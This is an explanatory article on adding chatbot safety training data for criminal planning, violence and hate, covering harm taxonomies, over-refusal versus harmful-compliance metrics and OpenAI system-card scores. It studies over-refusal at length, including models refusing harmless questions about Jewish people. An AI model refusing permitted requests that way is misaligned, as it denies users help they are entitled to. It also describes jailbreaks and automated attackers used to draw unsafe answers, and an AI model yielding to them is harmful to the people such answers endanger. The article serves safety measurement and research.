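# Expanding chatbot safety training data for criminal planning, violence and hate

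## Safety training data, harm categories and the two ways a chatbot can err

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This does not by itself teach the model which requests to refuse, so developers train it further on safety training data, which pairs sensitive or harmful requests with the responses they want the model to give. Developers sort the requests into harm categories, such as criminal planning, violence or hate. A taxonomy is a full list of these categories with the rules for what falls under each. A weak category is one in which the model errs more often than in others, or more often than its developer accepts. Developers often respond by adding examples in that category and training the model again.

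Expanding the safety training data may make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble the new examples. The model may also improve only on requests close to those examples, without the improvement transferring to categories, wordings or languages they don't include.

### How training uses an example

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the family is away. The developer could pair this request with a two-sentence refusal or with a safe completion, which helps as far as it can while leaving out the harmful part (here, perhaps, by advising the user to phone the neighbour or a locksmith). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA's report on its language model of that name, describes how the company makes this choice for a large collection of requests. Software first assigns each request a response mode: offer support such as a helpline, refuse with a brief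 explanation, or answer the benign part and ignore the rest. A model then writes a short piece of reasoning about what makes the request risky, followed by the response, and a classifier removes responses it flags as unsafe.

The plainest use of such examples is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the example response. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out, training lowers this quantity, averaged over all examples:

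−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the response (a word or a piece of one), and p is the probability the model gives to that token after the request and the earlier tokens. The examples mix ordinary requests and their answers with toxic requests and safe refusals. The same paper cites a 2023 result in which making about 5% of the examples safe refusals was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. That 95% is an average, so the model could still fail far more often in one category. The formula has no term for harm, so the examples have to show the model which requests to refuse and which to answer. Developers therefore include benign counterparts, which are harmless requests worded much like harmful ones ("How do burglars choose a house?"), and pair them with real answers.

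Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request so that it comes to favour the better one. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model directly on the pairs, without a separate scoring model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes pairs that favour a safe answer to a harmful prompt over an unsafe one, and pairs that favour a helpful answer to a harmless prompt over a needless refusal. To get the unsafe answers, NVIDIA either applied jailbreaks (wordings that get round a model's safety training) to harmful prompts or used the prompts unchanged and kept the responses that a classifier flagged as unsafe. To get the needless refusals, it instructed models to refuse harmless prompts. Bad answers can be scarce when they must come from the model being trained. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports 58,272 pairs for one model, but only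 5,088 concern harmful prompts, because the fine-tuned model never complied with most harmful prompts.

NVIDIA used its pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses for reinforcement learning. In this training, the chatbot writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and the chatbot is updated to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The developer supplies a request and a way of scoring the answer, and may not write an example answer. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA built one reinforcement learning environment to reduce needless refusals and another to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks. The jailbreak environment started from seed prompts, which are original requests that a developer turns into many variants. An automated attacker repeatedly rewrote each seed prompt and tried the rewrites on an early version of the model, and NVIDIA collected those that succeeded often.

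A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a chatbot's incoming requests or its responses. Its training examples pair a text with a label. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe one that Meta released. Members of Meta's red team labeled 13,997 prompts, each with a response, as safe or unsafe and by category. (In red-teaming, people or models deliberately try to draw unsafe answers from a model to find its weaknesses.) The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on three quarters of the data and kept the rest for evaluation. Llama Guard reads a conversation and outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with a list of the violated categories. More burglary examples in a guard's training data may lead it to block more burglary requests, but they don't change how often the chatbot itself would answer them. Anyone comparing unsafe-answer rates needs to know whether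 the developer tested the chatbot alone or with its guard.

### Two taxonomies for the same ground

Llama Guard has six categories. Four cover sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances and self-harm, and the other two are "Violence and Hate" and "Criminal Planning".

Under Violence and Hate, Meta's instructions for the guard prohibit helping people plan violence, encouraging it, and demeaning people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability. They allow information about violence and discrimination, including discussion of violent events in history. Under Criminal Planning, they prohibit condoning crime and helping with crimes such as theft, kidnapping and financial crime, especially if the person indicates that they may act on the help. A chatbot may explain how people commit crimes if the explanation is too general to use as a roadmap. It may also explain how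 crime-prevention systems work, but not how to defeat them.

Inan and colleagues add the rule that an item belongs under Criminal Planning only if it fits no other category, so planning an assault counts as violence even though it is also a crime. Criminal Planning was still the largest category in their data, with 3,915 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts, against 1,750 for Violence and Hate. Meta's published instructions for the guard omit this rule and allow several categories for one text, so someone who labelled requests from those instructions alone could put the assault under both categories.

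MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers that builds benchmarks, categorised these harms differently. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) listed thirteen categories, including violent crimes, non-violent crimes and hate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) kept those three in version 1.0, which has twelve categories. In both crime categories, a response may describe the crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. Violent crimes include murder, terrorism, assault and kidnapping. Non-violent crimes include theft, arson, fraud and hacking, as well as drug and weapons offences, which Llama Guard categorises separately. Hate covers responses that demean or dehumanise people for sensitive personal characteristics. The rules make exceptions for fiction and education, so a character in a story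 may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, and a chatbot may discuss the hateful views of the past.

Taxonomies classify some crimes differently. Inan and colleagues gave arson, kidnapping and theft as examples of criminal planning, whereas MLCommons' version 1.0 lists kidnapping as a violent crime and arson and theft as non-violent crimes. MLCommons also changed its own categories between versions. Version 0.5 made physical attacks on protected groups a subcategory of hate, but version 1.0 lists hate-motivated violence under violent crimes. Vidgen and colleagues wrote each test prompt to fit exactly one category, but concede that some, such as violent hate speech, fit two.

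Three mild requests show where the two schemes agree and where they part.

| Request | Llama Guard | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| "What happened in the Srebrenica massacre?" | Harmless: violent history is open to discussion | Harmless: a response may describe violent crimes |
| "Help me burgle a house while the owners are away" | Criminal Planning | Non-violent crimes |
| "Write a joke that demeans people of this religion" | Violence and Hate | Hate |

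Ghosh and colleagues judge the response and use the request only as context, so the table gives the category a chatbot would violate by complying with the request. A chatbot that answered the massacre question by praising the killers would fail under both schemes, even though the question is harmless.

The two schemes agree on whether each of the three requests is harmful, but they can lead a developer to different repairs. Suppose a model is tested on 100 requests for help with burglary, 100 for help with assault and 100 for demeaning jokes, and it gives unsafe answers to 8 of the burglary requests, 2 of the assault requests and 12 of the joke requests (the numbers are invented). Llama Guard's scheme puts assaults and jokes together under Violence and Hate, which has 14 failures in 200, or 7%, so Criminal Planning looks weaker at 8%. MLCommons separates them, so hate looks weakest at 12%,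 compared with 8% for non-violent crimes and 2% for violent crimes. Given the same answers, a developer using Llama Guard's scheme would write more burglary examples, and one using MLCommons would write more examples about jokes.

A single agreed scheme would remove this problem, but none exists yet. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, follows the MLCommons taxonomy as a common reference point but notes that several organisations keep their own definitions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) counts at least ten labelling schemes that do not match one another, and describes its own mapping between them as a matter of judgment.

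Benchmarks can also share a category name and still rank models differently. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran five benchmarks on 13 open models and tested whether the benchmarks ranked the models alike within a category. For fraud and deception, the rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.842, where 1 means an identical order. For hate, harassment and violence, the average was only 0.387. Within a single benchmark, that category's rankings correlated with those of other categories at 0.719, so a model's rank depended more on the choice of benchmark than on the harm being tested. They matched categories by name and call the analysis exploratory, and some of the disagreement may come from benchmarks using quite different prompts under the same name. The disagreement is still a problem for a developer who chooses a category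 to repair by its name.

### The two error rates

A chatbot errs when it answers a harmful request with unsafe content, and it errs when it refuses a harmless one. The two rates are:

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

The vertical bar means "given", so each rate is a share of its own group of requests. If a model answers 8 of 100 harmful requests unsafely and refuses 5 of 50 harmless ones, its harmful compliance rate is 8% and its over-refusal rate is 10%. Some papers call the harmful compliance rate the attack success rate.

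A plain refusal rate blurs the two groups. If h is the harmful share of the test, then

refusal rate = h × P(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − h) × P(refusal | harmless request)

and very different models can produce the same total. Figures in Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) happen to supply a good case. Microsoft tested its small Phi-3 models on XSTest, a public set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. A perfect model would refuse 200 of the 450, or 44%. Phi-3-mini's results work out at 46%, which looks almost ideal, but the model refused only 75% of the harmful prompts and also refused 23% of the harmless ones.

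Counting refusals of harmful requests is not enough to measure a chatbot's safety. A safe completion does no harm but would count as a failure because it is not a refusal, and a model can also apologize and then supply the instructions anyway. OpenAI, which scores its models by category, therefore uses whether the output breaks its policies as its main metric. A model can also achieve a high refusal rate on harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models only on refusals, and within ten training steps three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests.

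A low harmful compliance rate doesn't prove that a model is good, because the model may also refuse harmless prompts. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training on refusals of harmful political prompts cut unsafe behaviour on broader benchmarks from 26% to 0.14%, but the same model's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%. The paper concludes that the two results should be presented together. Anthropic reports both measures for its Claude Opus 5 model.

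Large-scale testing also usually relies on a judge model, a language model that labels responses as refusals, safe answers or unsafe answers. The labels depend heavily on the judge and its instructions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected one set of responses to the prompts of the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark and ran several scorers on it. The benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer as a failure, marked 97% of the responses as unsafe. The scorer from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, marked about 45%, and the one from JailbreakBench, which checks for specific harmful details, marked about 12%. A developer who changes the judge between two tests may therefore see an improvement, or a new weak category, that the training did not cause.

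### Measuring, adding examples and measuring again

Developers combine these steps in a cycle, which Microsoft called "break-fix" when it trained the Phi-3 models. Its staff assembled safety data, trained on them, used benchmarks to choose candidate models, passed those to an independent red team, and used the failures to decide what data to add in the next round. After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content on prompts that the red team had used. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a more automated version, which collects new successful attacks against each version of the model because earlier updates can introduce weaknesses. To measure the effect of retraining, developers need held-out test prompts, which they keep out of training along with every variant of the same seed prompt. Microsoft wrote part of its training data in response to the red team's reports, so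 the 75% reduction may include gains on requests similar to its training data. The figure also does not show how the models would handle kinds of harmful requests the red team never tried.

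## What developers' own evaluations show about weak categories

OpenAI scores each new model by harm category and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models. The main scores come from test sets it calls Production Benchmarks. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, reports these scores for six versions of the models behind the chatbot. The scores are enough to identify at least one persistently weak category, but they are much less useful for explaining why a category improved or worsened, because OpenAI says little about what it changed in training.

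### How the Production Benchmarks work

OpenAI's earlier tests, which it calls Standard evaluations, had become "relatively saturated", meaning models passed nearly everything. When every model scores close to 1, the scores don't show which categories are weak. OpenAI therefore built harder tests from conversations that represent difficult cases in real use, choosing cases its existing models did not yet handle well. It was already using these tests for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

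The "not_unsafe" score is the share of the model's final responses that don't break OpenAI's policy for the category being tested. A score of 0.9 means a harmful compliance rate of about 10% on that set of conversations. Safe completions and needless refusals both count as passing.

OpenAI runs the tests without system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that can block a response in ChatGPT, so users may see fewer unsafe answers than the scores suggest. For the August models, it also used ChatGPT's lowest reasoning settings, because most conversations run on them.

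OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, and it uses another method to estimate how often violations would occur there. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the new family, write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read more than 11,000 random replies, on average, to find one violation, so a test with a few dozen or a few hundred conversations has to concentrate on hard cases to find any failures.

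For its simulation, OpenAI used only text conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and it concedes that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. When it simulated GPT-5.5, the estimated rates typically differed from those in the model's real traffic by a factor of 1.2.

A lower score on a hard test also may not mean worse responses in live use. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, compared with 0.967 for the model it replaced, a drop OpenAI calls statistically significant. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model online, and it is still investigating the discrepancy.

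Choosing cases that existing models handled badly can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of difficult conversations, but not on the same ones. If a developer builds a test from the first model's failures, the first model will do very badly on it and the second will look much better, although the two are equally safe overall.

### Gore, violence and the August 2026 scores

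These are the August scores for the categories closest to criminal planning, violence and hate. The May and June columns show scores for updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. Luna is a faster, cheaper model than Sol. Higher scores are better, and the rows run from Sol's lowest score to its highest.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
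| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |

Gore is the weakest category for all six versions, even when the comparison includes the three categories left out here (self-harm, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors). It is also a narrow category, because OpenAI's gore policy prohibits only graphic or gratuitously gory content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) explains that violent role-play, violent ideation and help with violent acts fall under violent illicit behaviour instead. A chatbot could therefore fail the gore test by describing injuries in a horror story in graphic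 detail, even if it never helped anyone hurt a person.

Scores for violent illicit behaviour and gore can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the score for violent illicit behaviour rose slightly, from 0.901 to 0.913, while the score for gore fell from 0.812 to 0.604. The share of unsafe responses on the gore test roughly doubled, from 19% to 40%. A developer who saw only a combined "violence" score might have added examples about planning attacks, even though the model had got worse on gore.

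Gore then recovered to 0.797 with the May update and 0.827 with the June update. OpenAI does not attribute the recovery to extra training examples about gore, or to anything else, and the other scores don't suggest a repair aimed at gore. In the May update, every category rose except hate, which was already at 1.000. Sexual content, for instance, went from 0.836 to 0.989. A broad change to the model's training could produce this pattern, as could separate repairs in several categories or a change in the model's instructions.

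OpenAI reports using additional safety data in one area, the protection of users under 18. It used the data to train the model not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers, encourage age-restricted challenges or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. On a test about age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, the score rose from 0.725 for the June update to 0.865 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test about emotional reliance, it fell from 0.937 to 0.921. OpenAI describes the first change as a gain but also writes that it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. It compared successive models, which may differ in many ways. It would have to train two copies of one model, one with the data and one without, to isolate the data's effect.

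### New names and shifting scores

OpenAI renamed and merged some categories in May 2026. It had called the gore category "violence", and changed the name to distinguish it from requests for help with violent acts. The evaluation stayed the same, so the old "violence" scores are comparable with the later gore scores, not with those for violent illicit behaviour, despite the similar name.

OpenAI merged hate and harassment, previously separate categories with overlapping material, into a single evaluation to remove the duplication. Older hate scores therefore cover only part of what the merged category covers. If a hypothetical model scored 0.95 on hate before the merger and 0.90 on the combined evaluation afterwards, the harassment conversations might account for the entire drop.

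Scores can also change when the names don't. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant for both the May card and the August card, and the results differ:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant, August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.913 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
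| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |

In the May figures, hate was GPT-5.5 Instant's second-weakest category of these five, and a developer might well have responded by writing more training examples for it. In the August figures, the same model made no errors on hate. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that it tests the latest versions of older models, but it does not explain this jump. Both models moved to a perfect score together, so a change in the test or the grading is more likely than an improvement in each model.

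The gore result is more consistent across the two cards. The scores themselves differ, but in both cards they fall from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, by 0.164 in May and 0.208 in August. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards, but it reports models side by side within each card, so comparing them there avoids most of the problem.

### How much of a change is noise

For the May card, OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test to decide which changes were statistically significant. Two models answer the same conversations, and the test ignores every conversation that both pass or both fail. Call b the number that only the old model passed and c the number that only the new model passed. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c conversations is like a coin toss, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

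p = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)), with X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)

for any uneven split. If the new model fails nine conversations that the old one passed and passes one that the old one failed, p is about 0.02, which most researchers would call significant. With eight and two, p is about 0.11, which they wouldn't.

A visible drop in the August table's extremism scores may mean little. The scores take only three values, 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which fit 50, 49 and 48 passes out of 53. OpenAI does not give the size of the set, so 53 is an inference from rounded scores, and multiples of 53 would fit too. If the set does hold 53 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent decline from the June update amounts to two more failures. The 95% confidence interval around Sol's 0.906 (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) would run from about 0.80 to 0.96, a range that includes every other extremism score in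 the table. With 106 conversations, it would narrow only to about 0.83 to 0.95.

The paired test also shows no significant difference. If those two failures were the only cases where the models' results differed, p would be 0.5. OpenAI therefore counts the two models as comparable on extremism.

However, a model rated "comparable" may still be worse than its predecessor. On 53 conversations, it needs at least six more failures, an increase of about 11 percentage points, before the test gives p below 0.05. A model could go from three failures to eight, nearly tripling its harmful compliance rate, and still be "comparable". Developers who wait for a significant result before adding training examples will therefore miss some real weaknesses, but if they react to every increase, they will write examples for categories that never got worse.

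The results for hate look similar. The August scores of 0.982 and 0.965 are consistent with 56 and 55 passes out of 57, so the fall from a perfect score in the June update may come from two conversations. In the May card, the score for hate fell further (from 0.904 to 0.827) than the score for sexual content (from 0.857 to 0.806), but only the fall in sexual content was statistically significant. This could be because the test set for sexual content was larger or because fewer of its results improved.

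In the August table, all six versions score lower on extremism than on hate. Their agreement is only limited evidence that extremism is the weaker category, because they all answered the same tests, and one unusually hard group of extremism conversations could lower every version's score. In the May card, all four models tested scored lower on hate than on extremism.

Gore is again the exception, because OpenAI reports a significant difference between the June update and both new models. Sol scored lower, at 0.765, and Luna scored higher, at 0.865. Luna's gain is under four percentage points. If OpenAI used the McNemar test again, with a 5% threshold, a gain that small could be significant only with at least about 150 conversations. The evidence that models differ on gore is therefore probably much stronger than the evidence that they differ on extremism or hate.

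Testing many categories at once also makes false alarms more likely. In the July simulation, OpenAI called a change significant if p was below 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons. A developer who compares ten unchanged categories at that threshold should expect about one false alarm. OpenAI found significant changes in two categories. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI found no significant change for harassment.

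### Violent intent spread over a conversation

Most of the examples so far involve obviously harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also covers conversations about violence and self-harm in which no single message typically reveals the user's intent. A user might ask about a former colleague's working hours, complain about him a few messages later, and then ask how long the police take to reach the building. Each message could be innocent on its own, so the model has to consider them together to recognize the danger and de-escalate.

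OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of these evaluations. It also ran the prompts with "safety context", a system-level safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Results with that safeguard measure the whole system, so they are weaker evidence of what the model learned in training. The tests nonetheless show a gap in the simplest kind of safety training data, which pairs one request with one response. To fix this, developers probably need to train on whole conversations, including benign ones in which similar questions do not lead to harm.

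Astra can also act on a user's behalf by browsing or using other software, and OpenAI grades these actions as well as the final response. OpenAI found Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when users asked for help planning a violent attack or committing fraud. The Production Benchmarks for Astra also take actions into account, and OpenAI now calls their metric the safe completion rate. Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all the safety evaluations.

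OpenAI does believe that one set of violence results reflects its robustness training, which used data generated by attacker models. For the test, it collected jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and measured how often each model refused to give unsafe help. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 21.6% of the jailbreaks in the "moderate" violence set and 48.3% of those in the "severe" set. Astra withstood 94.7% and 98.3%.

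The jump overstates the progress because the attackers wrote the prompts specifically to defeat older models. OpenAI notes that low scores for those models were to be expected. Astra's scores are more informative, because half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Even if all of Astra's failures fell in that half, it would still have withstood about 89% of that attacker's moderate violence prompts and 97% of the severe ones, so the improvement transferred to prompts from a new attacker. But these results concern ways of disguising a violent request, and they don't show whether extra examples about violence would fix a model that answers plain violent requests badly.

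### Whether the models refuse more harmless requests

OpenAI checks that these gains don't come from refusing more by plotting how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. It reports that Astra improves on both measures compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. OpenAI also reports improvements on both measures for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models released later in September, but adds that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

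Over-refusal can nevertheless rise in one subject while it falls overall. The clearest figures in the GPT-6 card are for biology:

| Model | Unsafe answers, severe requests | Over-refusals, benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5% | 4.2% |

All three GPT-6 models gave far fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also refused more harmless questions. OpenAI describes the increase in refusals as modest for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Many people would accept that tradeoff in biology, where a single unsafe answer could do great harm. It might be less worthwhile for gore, where the harmless requests include crime fiction and war reporting. The August table doesn't include over-refusal rates, so we can't tell from it.

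### Repairs to GPT-6.2

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing the models become easier to jailbreak, but that this only partly mitigated the problem.

SecureBio, an outside tester, caught another weakness before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model's safeguards against biological misuse. With the system-level classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biological screening, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused more often. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. The updated variant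 refused every request in that benchmark.

OpenAI's quick repair may not have involved new training data, because SecureBio describes its variants as the same model checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with different safeguard configurations. Every variant had refused the requests from the start when the full production safeguards were on, so testing only the complete product would have missed the weakness.

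SecureBio had also measured both kinds of error for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%.

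## What benchmark studies show when models are compared category by category

OpenAI's published scores mostly compare its own models. Independent researchers can give the same prompts to models from many developers, which helps show whether a weakness in one category is specific to one model or common to most. Their results so far suggest that the weakest category varies a good deal from model to model. Hate is a special case because models often refuse harmless requests about it even when they rarely give unsafe answers.

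### Two errors across 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, though their tables list 22. They collected over 7.1 million responses to prompts from four public test sets: OR-Bench, ToxiGen, XSTest and BOLD. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that look risky and 655 toxic ones. ToxiGen has about 251,000 prompts, half of them toxic, covering 13 demographic groups. BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts based on Wikipedia. Two judge models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled the responses, and the main results use Llama's labels.

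These are the OR-Bench results for five of the models:

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between models' over-refusal rates and their harmful compliance rates. They conclude that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts is almost no help in predicting how it handles harmful ones. If models simply traded one error for the other, those with high over-refusal rates would have low harmful compliance rates, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

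That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, a model from India that did badly on both measures. The correlation between the two OR-Bench rates is about −0.02 across all 22 listed models, but about −0.38 without Airavata, which would be a moderate trade-off. With so few models, even that could be due to chance. The trade-off also isn't inevitable, since Qwen-2.5-7B made few errors of either kind.

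Most of the audited models came out before 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. Old results would be more useful if refusal behaviour changed little between versions of a model, but on ToxiGen the over-refusal rate rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 17.08% for Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B. These changes count against Al Hasan and Biswas's claim that refusal behaviour stays fairly stable within a model family. The result of their statistical test comparing the Llama and Qwen families was also not significant.

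### Needless refusals and unsafe answers about hate

ToxiGen's prompts are sorted by demographic group, so researchers can look for weaknesses inside the hate category. A simple comparison of refusal rates can mislead them, because some groups have a larger share of toxic prompts than others, and models refuse toxic prompts more often. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore calculate what the refusal rate for group C would be if its prompts had the same mix as the whole test set:

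adjusted refusal rate = P(toxic) × P(refusal | C, toxic) + P(harmless) × P(refusal | C, harmless)

Suppose 60% of the prompts about one group are toxic, compared with 50% in the whole set, and a model refuses 40% of the toxic prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. The model's raw refusal rate for the group is 28%, but its adjusted rate is 25%. The three-point gap comes entirely from the extra toxic prompts: (0.40 − 0.10) × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.03.

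In the audit's group-by-group table, the largest gap is only 1.16 percentage points, for Llama-3-8B on prompts about physical disability. Contrary to the table's caption, a positive gap is not evidence that a model over-protects a group. If a group's prompts have the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts as the whole set, the gap is zero no matter how often the model refuses harmless prompts about that group. The adjustment also treats all toxic prompts alike, so it can't correct for a group whose toxic prompts are unusually vicious.

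The over-refusal and harmful compliance rates don't need this adjustment, because each covers only one kind of prompt. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people, about twice its average for all groups. The related Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. But Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to only 0.19% of toxic prompts about Jewish people. It needs benign counterparts to antisemitic requests, since more examples of refusing those requests would do little for it and might make its over-refusal worse.

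Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.22% of toxic ToxiGen prompts overall. It also refused half of the harmless ToxiGen prompts. A developer would have to train it both to reject attacks on people with mental disabilities and to answer harmless prompts about demographic groups.

Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety training data concentrate on prominent racial and religious groups and contain too few attacks on disabled people. They acknowledge that they can't verify this from the models' behaviour. Their figures also support the idea less than the paper suggests, since mental disability is clearly the weakest group only for Airavata. DeepSeek-R1-7B has its lowest harmful compliance rate on that group. Even if the weakness were consistent across models, establishing its cause would require inspecting the training data or running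 a controlled training experiment.

### Cyber threats, violence and hate in newer models

Many models now score nearly perfectly on old public prompts, which developers may have used in training. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) had a language model write new harmful requests based on documented AI incidents, then added reworded variants. They tested the requests on three small models and used the results to guide the next round of writing.

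The researchers then used a second group of models to select prompts, favouring those that many models failed and those that best separated good models from bad ones. They measured separation as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that respond safely. This is highest, at 0.25, when half the models respond safely, and zero when all do. They kept 1,768 of 4,656 candidates and tested 24 models that were not used in the selection.

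The table shows the share of responses that the judge model labelled unsafe in four of the nine harm categories:

| Model | Cyber threats | Violence | Illegal activity | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 models | 22% | 17% | 16% | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9% | 50.3% | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.0% | 31.9% | 15.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.3% | 7.6% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% |
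| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Deniz and colleagues describe the order of the categories as consistent across model families, but their figures show many exceptions. Cyber threats were the weakest category for only 12 of the 24 models. Grok 4.1 Fast did much worse on hate than on illegal activity, and GPT-5 mini did worse on hate than on any of the other three categories in the table. The seven least safe models account for about 70% of the average for cyber threats. A developer who relied on the average could easily write examples for a category that its model already handles well.

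GPT-5 mini and all five Qwen3.5 models did worst on toxic language, which SSP-Bench separates from hate. Qwen3.5-27B's rate there was 8.3%, but the percentages suggest that the category has only 72 prompts, so this would be six unsafe answers. Merging toxic language with hate, which appears to have 221 prompts, would have hidden the model's clearest weakness, because its combined rate would have been about 2%, almost the same as for cyber threats.

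Deniz and colleagues also tested the models on harmless prompts that were close to being harmful. On average, the models refused 16.3% of those about hate and discrimination, the highest rate for any category, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Hate also had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers. For many of these models, more harmful examples about hate would address unsafe answers, which are a smaller problem in this category than needless refusals.

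In this study, unlike in the 21-model audit, the two errors were closely linked. Models that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. Nine of the models in the audit had harmful compliance rates below 0.5% on OR-Bench, which left little variation to correlate with refusals of harmless prompts. SSP-Bench favours prompts on which models disagree, and these may be especially good at detecting a general tendency to refuse.

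Like OpenAI's scores, the 22% average for cyber threats comes from deliberately hard prompts, so it does not estimate how often chatbots fail in real use. Selecting hard prompts may also have changed the order of the categories, because it raises the failure rate most in categories where many of the original candidate prompts were easy.

### Whether other benchmarks find the same order

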